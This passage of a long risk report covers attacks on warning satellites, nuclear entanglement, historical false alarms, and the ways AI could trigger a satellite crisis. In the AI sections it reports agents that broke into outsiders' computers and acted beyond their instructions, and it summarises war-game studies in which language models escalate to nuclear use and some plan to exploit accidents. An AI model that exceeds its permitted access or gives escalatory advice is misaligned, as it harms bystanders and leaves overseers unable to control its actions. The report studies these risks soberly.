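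| Physical attack | Destroys the satellite or its ground station | No | Usually for a missile, less easily for another satellite |

A reversible attack on a satellite destroys nothing, but it could still provoke a nuclear power. The victim does not know that the satellite will recover, and a short interruption at the wrong moment could hide a missile launch. It may also tempt an attacker who would never risk blowing up a satellite.

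Computer intrusion is especially likely to leave the victim unsure who is responsible and why. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a commercial communications satellite. Western governments did not publicly blame Russia until May, and a president facing a possible nuclear attack could not wait that long. Officers who find an intruder that has done no damage may also be unable to tell whether the purpose is spying or sabotage.

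Satellites in high orbits are hard to hit from the ground because a missile takes hours to reach them, but another satellite could already be close by. Ars Technica's *Three's a party* (2026) reports that the United States and China have for years sent satellites to inspect others in high orbits, and that a suspected Russian inspector, or weapon, has now joined them. A government whose satellite failed soon after one of these visits would naturally suspect the visiting satellite.

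The most destructive method would be a nuclear explosion in space. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reports that Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon that could damage thousands of satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Russia denies developing one. German media, citing intelligence sources, report that Russia could put such a weapon in orbit by the end of 2026 (Höller, 2026, *Russia may launch nuke-laden satellite by year's end, German report warns*). An explosion in low orbit would mainly threaten satellites there, including the large networks that the United States is building partly to make its warning system harder to destroy.

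### One satellite, two jobs

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites or networks for both nuclear and conventional military tasks. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect long-range nuclear missiles, but they also warn troops about shorter-range conventional missiles and help missile defences intercept them. Hayes notes that the two warning networks share satellites and ground stations, so a fault or an attack could affect both.

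In *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019), Acton imagines Russia fighting a conventional war in Europe while American defences shoot down its non-nuclear missiles. Russia attacks the early-warning satellites that support those defences to get more of its missiles through, but the attack also makes it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear strike.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

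One way that blinding a satellite could provoke a nuclear power is through *misinterpreted warning*. In the example, Washington might conclude that Russia had blinded the satellites to hide a coming nuclear strike. The United States might then put its nuclear forces on higher alert or threaten to use them, and Russia might take this as preparation for an American strike.

Another is the *damage-limitation window*. If nuclear war seems unavoidable, the United States plans to destroy as many of the enemy's nuclear weapons as it can before they are fired. If the satellites and communications it needs for this came under attack, or seemed about to, American leaders might fear that they would be unable to limit the damage later and feel pressure to act at once. Acton has since added that he does not think such an operation could succeed against Russia or China, but leaders might believe it could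 and act on that belief.

The third, *crisis instability*, is the pressure to use weapons before losing them. A government that can no longer detect incoming missiles may worry that a surprise attack would destroy its own missiles on the ground. This pressure would be strongest for a country that relied on land-based missiles and doubted that enough would survive to retaliate.

Acton thinks Russia or China would have strong reasons to attack American warning systems in a conventional war, and that even a limited attack could seriously damage them. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Russian planners regard destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. So if the United States lost several satellites, its leaders could not assume that Russia intended to keep the war conventional.

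On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia and appear to have damaged both of its radars, Podvig reports in *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukrinform's *Satellite images show scale of destruction following strike* says some experts think Ukraine chose the station because it could detect conventional missiles supplied by the United States. If so, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear warning system for a conventional purpose.

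The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that countries have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional uses before without causing a nuclear war. It adds that entanglement can even deter attacks, because leaders may decide that such targets are too risky. But the Armavir attack is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. The same attack by the United States would have alarmed Russia far more.

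### What nuclear policies say

The United States made its most explicit threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy. The review said the country might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack, such as one on nuclear command systems or on "warning and attack assessment capabilities". The 2022 review dropped those examples and said the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", but the country still aimed to deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious effects. An attack on warning satellites could fall within that range.

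Acton considers the 2018 threat disproportionate and says an enemy might dismiss it as a bluff. A vaguer threat has a similar problem, because an enemy can more easily persuade itself that a brief or limited attack would not trigger it.

Russia's current nuclear policy, issued in November 2024, lists several conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including enemy action against critical state or military facilities that would disrupt a nuclear response. The text does not mention satellites or say whether a temporary failure would be enough, but an attack on several warning satellites or radars could qualify. The 2020 version contained much the same condition and was in force when Ukraine struck the warning radar at Armavir. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so meeting a condition does not commit it to using them.

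China says it will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated this promise in a 2025 policy paper on arms control, with no exception for attacks on its warning systems. Under that policy, blinding a Chinese satellite could not justify a nuclear response. But if China adopts launch under attack, a false warning could lead its leaders to break the promise by mistake, because they would think they were retaliating.

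### How a crisis changes the meaning of an outage

Officers who lose contact with a satellite have to consider how likely an attack seemed before the loss. Bayes' rule shows how to combine that judgement with the new evidence:

odds after the loss = odds before the loss × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sudden loss of data is if someone is attacking the satellite than if nobody is. In this invented example, the ratio is 500.

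- **In calm times**, officers put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100,000 before the loss. Afterwards the odds are 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200, so the chance of an attack is about 0.5%.
- **In a crisis**, they put the odds at 1 to 100 before the loss. Afterwards the odds are 500 to 100, or 5 to 1, so the chance of an attack is about 83%.

Officers who would call an engineer about a failed satellite in calm times might wake the president over the same failure in a crisis.

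The 83% is the chance that someone has attacked the satellite, however, not that nuclear missiles are on their way. If one in ten such attacks came just before a nuclear strike, the chance of a strike would be about 8%. That would still be terrifying, but leaders would have much more reason to wait than if it were 83%. Leaders who know about entanglement are less likely to confuse the two figures, because they know an enemy might attack the satellite for other reasons.

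A strong solar storm can also lower the likelihood ratio, because it makes satellites more likely to fail without an attack. If the storm cut the ratio from 500 to 50, the chance of an attack in the crisis would fall from 83% to 33%.

### Four false alarms

Warning systems have given false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

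On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, command posts were receiving different figures, and the sensors had detected nothing. The alert ended within the hour, but the same fault caused another three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, because sunlight was reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that anyone would start a war with so few missiles, and Soviet radars had not detected any. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) reports that he thought the odds were about 50-50 that the alert was real and decided to call it a false alarm. He later said it took 23 minutes to be sure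 that nothing had happened.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

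The Cato Institute's *Reducing a Common Danger* points out that satellites helped reassure leaders in three of these cases and caused the alarm in the fourth. In 1995, for example, Russia could see from its satellites that the United States had not launched missiles from its own territory. A country that had lost its satellites would not have had this reassurance.

### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

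The argument for the safeguards is that people checked each alarm against other evidence and found that it did not fit. They also had plenty of practice. According to a 1980 report to the US Senate, American officers had to assess whether a signal might be a threat on 147 occasions in 18 months, and none led to a nuclear launch.

Petrov was not the only safeguard in 1983. Hendrickx notes in *EKS* that more senior officers might well have called off the alarm. Podvig, in the *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces, also questions the popular story that Petrov saved the world and argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone.

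The case for luck is that small changes could have made each alarm more convincing. The 1983 fault might have produced a false report of 500 missiles instead of five, and another officer might have trusted the new system more. That alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, when Soviet relations with the United States were very bad. But none of the four alarms happened during a war between nuclear powers, when an attack would already have seemed much more likely.

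That four alarms passed without a war is also only weak evidence that the system is safe. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through all four. The safeguards probably did work, but in fairly favourable conditions, and nobody knows how well they would work during a war.

### When the signal disappears

These four cases are an imperfect guide to how officers would react to a blinded satellite, because in each of them officers received a false signal of attack rather than losing the signal altogether. Officers can check a false signal by looking for the missiles with other sensors, and if nothing has exploded after half an hour, they know it was false. But a blinded satellite's signal may stay lost for days, leaving officers without the data they would have used to check for an attack.

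Losing a warning satellite is less urgent in one way than an alert of approaching missiles, because leaders may have hours to investigate. But if the enemy seems ready to attack, leaders may feel they have to prepare for a strike they would now detect late or not at all.

American commanders have faced this problem at least twice. On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with both the early-warning radar in Greenland and the country's air defence headquarters. An attack seemed the obvious explanation, because separate lines were supposed to prevent a single fault from cutting off both. Bomber crews prepared to take off. In fact, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. An aircraft flying near the radar confirmed that it was intact.

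On 23 May 1967, the Soviet Union seemed to be jamming several American warning radars in the far north. The US Air Force began preparing more aircraft for war. Its space weather forecasters then explained that a powerful solar storm was interfering with the radars, and the aircraft stayed on the ground.

In both cases, officers treated a loss of data as a possible attack and took military steps before they knew the cause. They found the cause quickly because they had another source of information that the fault had not affected.

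### Can backup sensors remove the danger?

A country with several satellites, a ring of radars and secure missile submarines should be able to lose one satellite without panicking. Hayes describes further backups in the American system. Two ground sites can run at the same time, some relay stations are designed to survive an attack, and staff can pass on warnings by voice if the computers fail.

Russia has even managed without any early-warning satellites. Podvig reported in February 2015 that Russia had lost all of them, and Russia did not launch the first of its new type until November. It relied on its radars during those months, and no nuclear crisis followed, although relations with the West were poor after it annexed Crimea the year before. This is the best evidence that losing satellites need not be dangerous. But the old satellites had worn out gradually and Russia knew why, whereas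 a sudden, unexplained loss would be much more worrying.

Backup radars also change the calculation. In the crisis example, the chance of a nuclear strike after the satellite failed was about 8%. Suppose the radars would detect 95% of such strikes within 15 minutes and almost never raise a false alarm. If they detect nothing in that time, the chance that a strike was already under way falls below 0.5%. Leaders would have a strong reason to keep waiting, although the enemy could still launch missiles later.

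Radars detect missiles later than satellites do, and most American warning radars face the northern routes that missiles from Russia and China would normally take. Stein notes that Russia's Sarmat missile, which it tested in May 2026, is meant to be able to take the longer route over Antarctica. Satellites would matter more for detecting a missile on that route. An attacker might also hit radars and satellites together, and the 1961 failure shows that backups can share a weakness nobody has noticed. Acton adds that the United States reduced the number of backups in its nuclear command system after the Cold War to save money.

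The argument about backups is therefore strongest when a single American satellite fails in calm times. It is much weaker if several sensors fail at once during a war, or if the victim has few satellites and plans to launch under attack. Russia and China may fit that last description better than the United States does, but they publish too little about their systems for outsiders to be sure.

Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional tasks would reduce the danger more directly, but Acton points out that this would be slow and expensive, since countries would need more satellites. It would be cheaper to make sure leaders and military planners understand how an enemy might misread an attack on a satellite. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn't Have To* (2026) suggests that governments could agree to leave certain satellites alone. Such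 an agreement would be hard to negotiate while those satellites also supported conventional forces, because each side would be giving up a useful military target and might suspect the other of using the agreement to protect those forces.

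## Could AI set off a satellite crisis, and would governments overreact?

AI could plausibly help someone disable a commercial satellite network, but nobody has shown that it could blind the satellites that watch for nuclear attack. Governments have so far reacted calmly to losing satellite services, although none was expecting a nuclear strike at the time.

AI could contribute to a crisis in four ways, and each depends on some steps that nobody has yet observed.

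| Route | What it requires | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious actor uses AI to break into a satellite's control or ground systems | A way into the operator's network and the skill to use it | Hackers have disabled a commercial network, and state hackers have used language models to research satellites | AI helping anyone to reach a warning satellite |
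| A careless actor's software or AI agent disables satellites by mistake | Permission to change the operator's systems, or an unintended connection to them | Faulty software has cut off a global network, and AI agents have attacked outsiders' computers | An AI agent disabling a satellite |
| AI that interprets warning data mistakes an outage for an attack | A role in the warning system and officers who trust it | Automated air defences have misidentified friendly aircraft | The same mistake in a nuclear warning system |
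| AI advice makes leaders respond more harshly | Advisers who consult a model | Language models have escalated simulated crises | Leaders following such advice in a real nuclear crisis |

### The attack on Viasat

The best-documented attack on a satellite service involved no known use of AI. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers who had got into the ground network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides internet access across Europe, disabled users' modems. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the satellite's American owner, Viasat, says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company found no evidence that the hackers had damaged the satellite or its supporting ground stations. It largely stabilised the network within hours but had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

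The attack hit a part of the network that mainly served households, and Viasat's direct government customers kept their connections. Even so, a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, according to a Reuters headline listed in CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

The damage also spread well beyond Ukraine. In Germany, the operator of 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor them remotely, though they kept producing electricity. Like those behind NotPetya, the attackers were careless about harming people in other countries.

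No government outside Ukraine retaliated with force for the 2022 Viasat hack, although it disabled equipment in several NATO countries. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the investigation led to sanctions on Russia. This is good evidence that governments can tolerate the side effects of an attack on a commercial network. But the victims lost internet access, not the ability to detect a nuclear attack, and governments had weeks to decide how to respond.

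### Why a warning satellite is a harder target

A commercial satellite network has to be easy to reach because customers, staff and suppliers all need access, and it may have millions of customers with equipment in their homes. The World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) describes the ground systems as especially vulnerable because operators often build them from ordinary office technology.

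A military warning satellite has few users, and its operators encrypt their commands and keep the control network separate from the public internet. Engineers also design the most important satellites to withstand radiation and jamming. An attacker would need a way onto an isolated network, knowledge of equipment that is not on sale, and enough time inside to use that knowledge undetected. AI could help with the knowledge, but it cannot connect an attacker to a network it has no way of reaching.

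Isolation can fail, however. In 2008, malicious software got into the US military's classified networks, which were separate from the internet. The military took more than a year to remove it.

The two kinds of target are also becoming harder to separate. Armies now depend on commercial satellites. *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that a Starlink disruption in autumn 2026 left Ukrainian forces without a connection. The United States is also adding large numbers of cheaper satellites to its warning system. In July 2024 the Space Force was still studying whether future missile-tracking satellites needed protection against nuclear explosions, according to *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* (Albon, 2024). An attacker might therefore find some parts of the warning system much easier to disrupt than others.

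### Breaking in with AI's help

Hackers already attack the space industry often. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 operations in 2025 by searching criminal forums, hundreds of Telegram channels and other public sources. Security experts reported a 400% surge in attacks during the Iran war, according to Bernstein (2026), in *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say*. These counts are hard to interpret because hackers exaggerate, victims keep quiet, and an attack on a satellite company may not reach its satellites.

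AI seems to have played a modest part in these attacks so far. In Pultarova's Space.com article *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Poirier says there has been no known AI-enabled cyberattack on space systems. But in 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI revealed that Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, had used language models to look up satellite communications and radar. Andrzej Olchawa, another researcher quoted in the article, says people who know nothing about the space industry can now understand technical documents that once took long study.

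Trainers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, told Pultarova that an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years. They worry most about hackers steering one satellite into another, which could scatter thousands of fragments through the orbits that most satellites use. Many older satellites have no protection against hackers. The trainers' forecast is a judgement based on exercises with simulated satellites, and their work preparing people for attacks may make them more inclined to expect one.

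An AI-aided attack on a commercial operator's ground network already looks feasible, since by May 2026 leading models could sometimes take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Attacking a military warning system would be much harder. A state might manage it after years of spying, and AI could speed up its work, but a small group would probably fail even with AI.

A small group might provoke a clash between two nuclear powers without reaching a warning satellite. It could disable a commercial network that one power's army relied on and leave clues pointing to the other. Strategists call a war that a third party starts this way a catalytic war. Nobody has done this with satellites, and the group would have to fool two intelligence services, both looking hard for the culprit. It would have the best chance in the first hours, before investigators had much evidence.

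Defenders are using AI as well. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026) describes an AI-assisted product that is helping check the resilience of Viasat's network. Operators can fix ground software quickly but may be unable to fix a satellite launched 15 years ago.

### Outages that nobody intended

Satellite services also fail without an attacker. In July 2025 a software failure at Starlink cut off millions of users around the world, including Ukrainian troops at the front, for about two and a half hours. In July 2019 a fault on the ground stopped Europe's Galileo navigation satellites from providing usable signals for about six days. Neither failure caused a military crisis. The operators acknowledged both failures, and no government had a strong reason to suspect an enemy.

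An AI agent could cause a similar failure if an operator let it change live systems and it sent a faulty command to every satellite. It could also reach a network it was never meant to touch, as agents did during the 2026 cybersecurity tests. No publicly known agent has disabled a satellite. Operators of warning satellites have good reason not to give an agent such access, so this kind of accident is much more likely at a commercial company.

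For warning satellites, a government that carelessly uses an AI agent to attack an enemy is more worrying than other careless actors. An agent sent into the network of the enemy's conventional forces could follow an overlooked connection and disrupt the enemy's warning system too.

The attackers may also be unable to explain the disruption. Anthropic took months to find some of its agents' break-ins, even though it had the records. A government whose agent had acted outside its instructions might deny responsibility in good faith, and an enemy that traced the disruption back to that government would conclude that it was lying. A hotline between the two would be of little use until the responsible government learned what its agent had done.

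### Software that reads the warnings

The United States wants more AI in missile defence. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI that could identify missile and space threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Neither plan would let AI make nuclear decisions, but if nuclear commanders used the same software to interpret a sudden loss of data, a mistake could reach the president.

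An AI system could easily mistake satellite failures for a nuclear attack. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test the system on simulations. An unfamiliar combination of failures might look more like a simulated attack than like any outage in the training data.

AI could also make it less reliable to check one kind of sensor against another. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will raise one on the same day about once in a million days. Then suppose one AI program interprets the data from both, and on one day in 10,000 it makes an error that causes both to appear to show an attack. False agreement is then about 100 times as likely, but officers still see two sensors that seem to confirm each other.

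Automated defences have already made fatal identification errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later another Patriot killed an American pilot. The Patriot followed rules written by engineers and did not use modern AI, but its operators had the same problem of judging a machine's classification with almost no time to check it.

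The Federation of American Scientists calls the tendency to accept such conclusions automation bias, and expects it to be worst when people are rushed or overloaded. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system because it has been wrong before. Those who rely on a system for years may lose the skill to do the work themselves. Having a person approve each decision is therefore only a partial safeguard.

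The best argument for using AI here is that it could also prevent false alarms. A good system might detect within seconds that a solar storm was affecting several satellites at once, or that a failure matched a known software fault. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits for nuclear security. This benefit seems most likely if AI suggests innocent explanations for officers to check, and at least one source of warning reaches them without passing through the AI.

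### Language models in simulated crises

Advice is the easiest way for AI to influence a crisis, because an official only has to ask a model what to do. Researchers have studied what models might recommend by having them play national leaders.

Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models in separate trials. In each trial, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This early experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old.

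*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threats against the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear move or threat, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

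The games also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a harsher one. The opponent could not tell that the harsher move was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Some models planned to take advantage of an accident by letting the opponent think they were reckless. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, twice because an accident replaced a less extreme move that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

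GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is a reason to worry about asking a model for advice when time is short. But Payne's deadlines marked the end of the game, when a player who was behind would lose for good, which is different from the few minutes a president might have to assess a warning.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them crises, and varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on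 the model, but nuclear use alone in no more than 2%.

The studies' results differ partly because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a decision to use nuclear weapons, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up. The models were playing to win, had leaders' personalities to act out, and sometimes read that an opportunity might not come again.

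The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model gave at least one nuclear and one non-nuclear recommendation. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the country's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's model chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, but five of the eight models showed no significant change.

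For a satellite crisis, the most important limitation is that the models could not ask for more information, which is probably the best first response to an unexplained outage. When the team added "none of the above" as an answer to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

A model's behaviour can also change with its instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier simulated crisis with two simple changes that required no retraining, and escalation fell substantially. Military users could make similar changes. But a commander who wanted aggressive advice could probably get it by changing the instructions too.

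### How people behave in war games

In the most direct comparison of national security experts and language models, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. They agreed on many choices, but the models were significantly more aggressive overall and changed their answers more with the wording. The scenario had no nuclear options and the models are now old, so the study is only indirect evidence about the nuclear advice that current models would give.

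In other games, players faced threats to their own warning and command systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games with 580 players in a crisis between nuclear powers. Some players learned that an enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command system, and others learned that they could hack the enemy's. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, though it made some more willing to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Players confident that they could hack the enemy were more dangerous, because they planned bolder attacks on its nuclear forces.

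Those games involved command networks in general. American military games that included attacks on satellites seem to have gone worse. *Star-Crossed* (DeBlois, Garwin and colleagues, 2005) describes commanders who struck an enemy's satellites early and set off a much larger war, sometimes a nuclear one. A player who could no longer see what was happening might feel forced to attack everything. This is the closest evidence to the crisis examined here, but it is anecdotal. *Star-Crossed* does not give the number of games or compare them with games in which satellites kept working.

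People and models in a war game don't face the consequences that a real leader would. Language models have also learned from a lot of Cold War writing that treats nuclear strikes as moves in a contest, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. During past false alarms, officers and leaders looked for reasons to doubt the warning. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how readily a president would use nuclear weapons.

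They are more useful as evidence about the advice a president might receive. None of the experiments described here tested how much that advice would matter. A trial could do so by giving experienced officials the same satellite outage, letting half of them consult a model, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### What would count as an overreaction?

A response can be reasonable even if it later proves mistaken. If officers send bomber crews to their aircraft after losing a satellite and then learn that a battery failed, they have not necessarily overreacted. Their response should be judged by what they knew at the time and how easily they could reverse it.

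By this test, a nuclear launch because of a lost satellite would almost certainly be an overreaction. Let *p* be the chance that a nuclear attack is under way, *B* the harm that firing immediately would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing makes sense only if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as the harm that firing early could prevent, leaders would need to be more than 91% sure of an attack to justify firing. If the two were equally bad, they would still need to be more than 50% sure. In the previous section's invented crisis, the chance of a nuclear strike after the satellite failed was about 8%. Firing early would then have to prevent more than eleven times as much harm as a mistaken war would cause, and it could not stop missiles already in flight.

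Attacking the suspected culprit's ground stations with conventional weapons would usually be disproportionate too, at least until investigators had good evidence of who was responsible. It might be proportionate in a war where the enemy was openly destroying one satellite after another. Checking other sensors, waking the president and calling the other government would clearly be reasonable.

Raising the alert level of nuclear forces is the hardest case. A government that has lost part of its warning system has good reason to send submarines to sea and move its missile launchers, because this makes its forces more likely to survive. But the other side may see these moves as preparation for a strike and raise its own alert level. The Federation of American Scientists describes how each government acts on its own reading of the other's behaviour, and AI could speed up this exchange. Two governments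 could reach the edge of nuclear war by taking steps that each seemed sensible, so warning leaders not to overreact would not remove the danger.

### Hotlines, notices and pledges

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A less well-known agreement from 1971 requires each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, or with related communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and could help a government that suspects an attack to ask before it acts. But it relies on trust, and relations have been very poor since Russia invaded Ukraine.

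In 2000 the two countries agreed to a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where their officers would share early-warning data, but it never opened. The centre would have let each side reassure the other during an outage. The New START treaty, which banned interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance, expired in February 2026.

The United States and China have telephone links between their leaders and armed forces, but less practice using them during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The two countries have no equivalent of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement.

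Promptly disclosing ordinary outages would be cheaper than most other remedies. A government could tell its rivals when a warning satellite failed for technical reasons, so that they would not misread any precautions it took. Militaries dislike the idea because it reveals when they are partly blind. Commercial companies have less to hide. If a company knew that a faulty update had caused a failure, it could tell governments within minutes.

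Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions would remove one reason to attack warning systems, but the United States is doing the opposite. Its new low-orbit networks are meant both to warn of missiles and to guide defences against them. U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) reports that the secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced weapons in orbit in September 2026. Such weapons might deter attacks on American satellites, but they would also give rivals another reason to suspect an attack when one of their own satellites failed.

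The most prominent pledge on AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some form of this commitment, all except Israel and North Korea. The Biden-Xi statement is not legally binding, and outsiders would struggle to check whether any of the seven was keeping its commitment.

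A pledge about the launch decision also doesn't cover most of the ways AI could cause a satellite crisis. A president could keep full control of the launch order while relying on a warning that AI had misread and on options that AI had drafted. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that AI is making human miscalculation more likely. If so, promises about how AI may be used in warning systems would be more useful than further promises about the launch order.

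### Signs of growing or shrinking danger

The clearest bad sign would be a confirmed AI-aided break-in at a ground station or control network for warning satellites, even if the intruder did no damage. An AI agent accidentally disabling commercial satellites would be less serious, but it would turn one of the conjectures into an observed event. Such an accident would be more alarming if the agent's owners took weeks to realise they were responsible.

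Changes in how militaries work could matter as much as any attack. The danger would grow if a nuclear power ran all its warning data through a single AI system, or if officials in realistic war games chose harsher responses after consulting a model. It would also grow if a nuclear power raised its alert level over an outage that turned out to be a software fault.

It would be reassuring if warning crews in surprise exercises reliably recognised AI errors and used independent sensors to reach the right conclusion. Regular outage notices between the United States, Russia and China would also help, especially if they continued when relations were bad. The strongest evidence, though too dangerous to produce deliberately, would be a nuclear power losing a warning satellite without explanation during a serious crisis and waiting to respond until it knew why.

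## How likely are these disasters?

The main estimates of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic range from about 0.1% to 1.5%, depending partly on what AI can do, and they rely heavily on judgement. Researchers have also estimated the overall risks of financial crises and nuclear war, but there is much less evidence of how much AI adds to those risks.

### A 21% chance of what?

The highest estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over five years. For each, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

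On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. With practical, affordable precautions, the figure was 12%. At a steady rate, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year.

The category covers any deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, including biological attacks, attacks on banks and autonomous weapons. It leaves out most harm by careless actors. The 272 experts rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 of them answered for each risk.

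The main difficulty is defining a catastrophe. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The first threshold is much higher than the second. Officials often put a money value on preventing a death when they compare safety measures. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a figure of $8.75 million, taken from US emergency planners. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold, since it did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but it killed fewer than 2,000 people.

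Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, which is close to the original threshold but only about a tenth of the new one.

If the whole 21% referred to losses of more than $100 billion, and each tenfold increase in size made a disaster a tenth as likely, the chance of one as bad as a million deaths would be about 0.24% over the five years. If each tenfold increase made a disaster a third as likely instead, the chance would be about 2.5%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, so the 21% is a poor guide to the chance of mass death.

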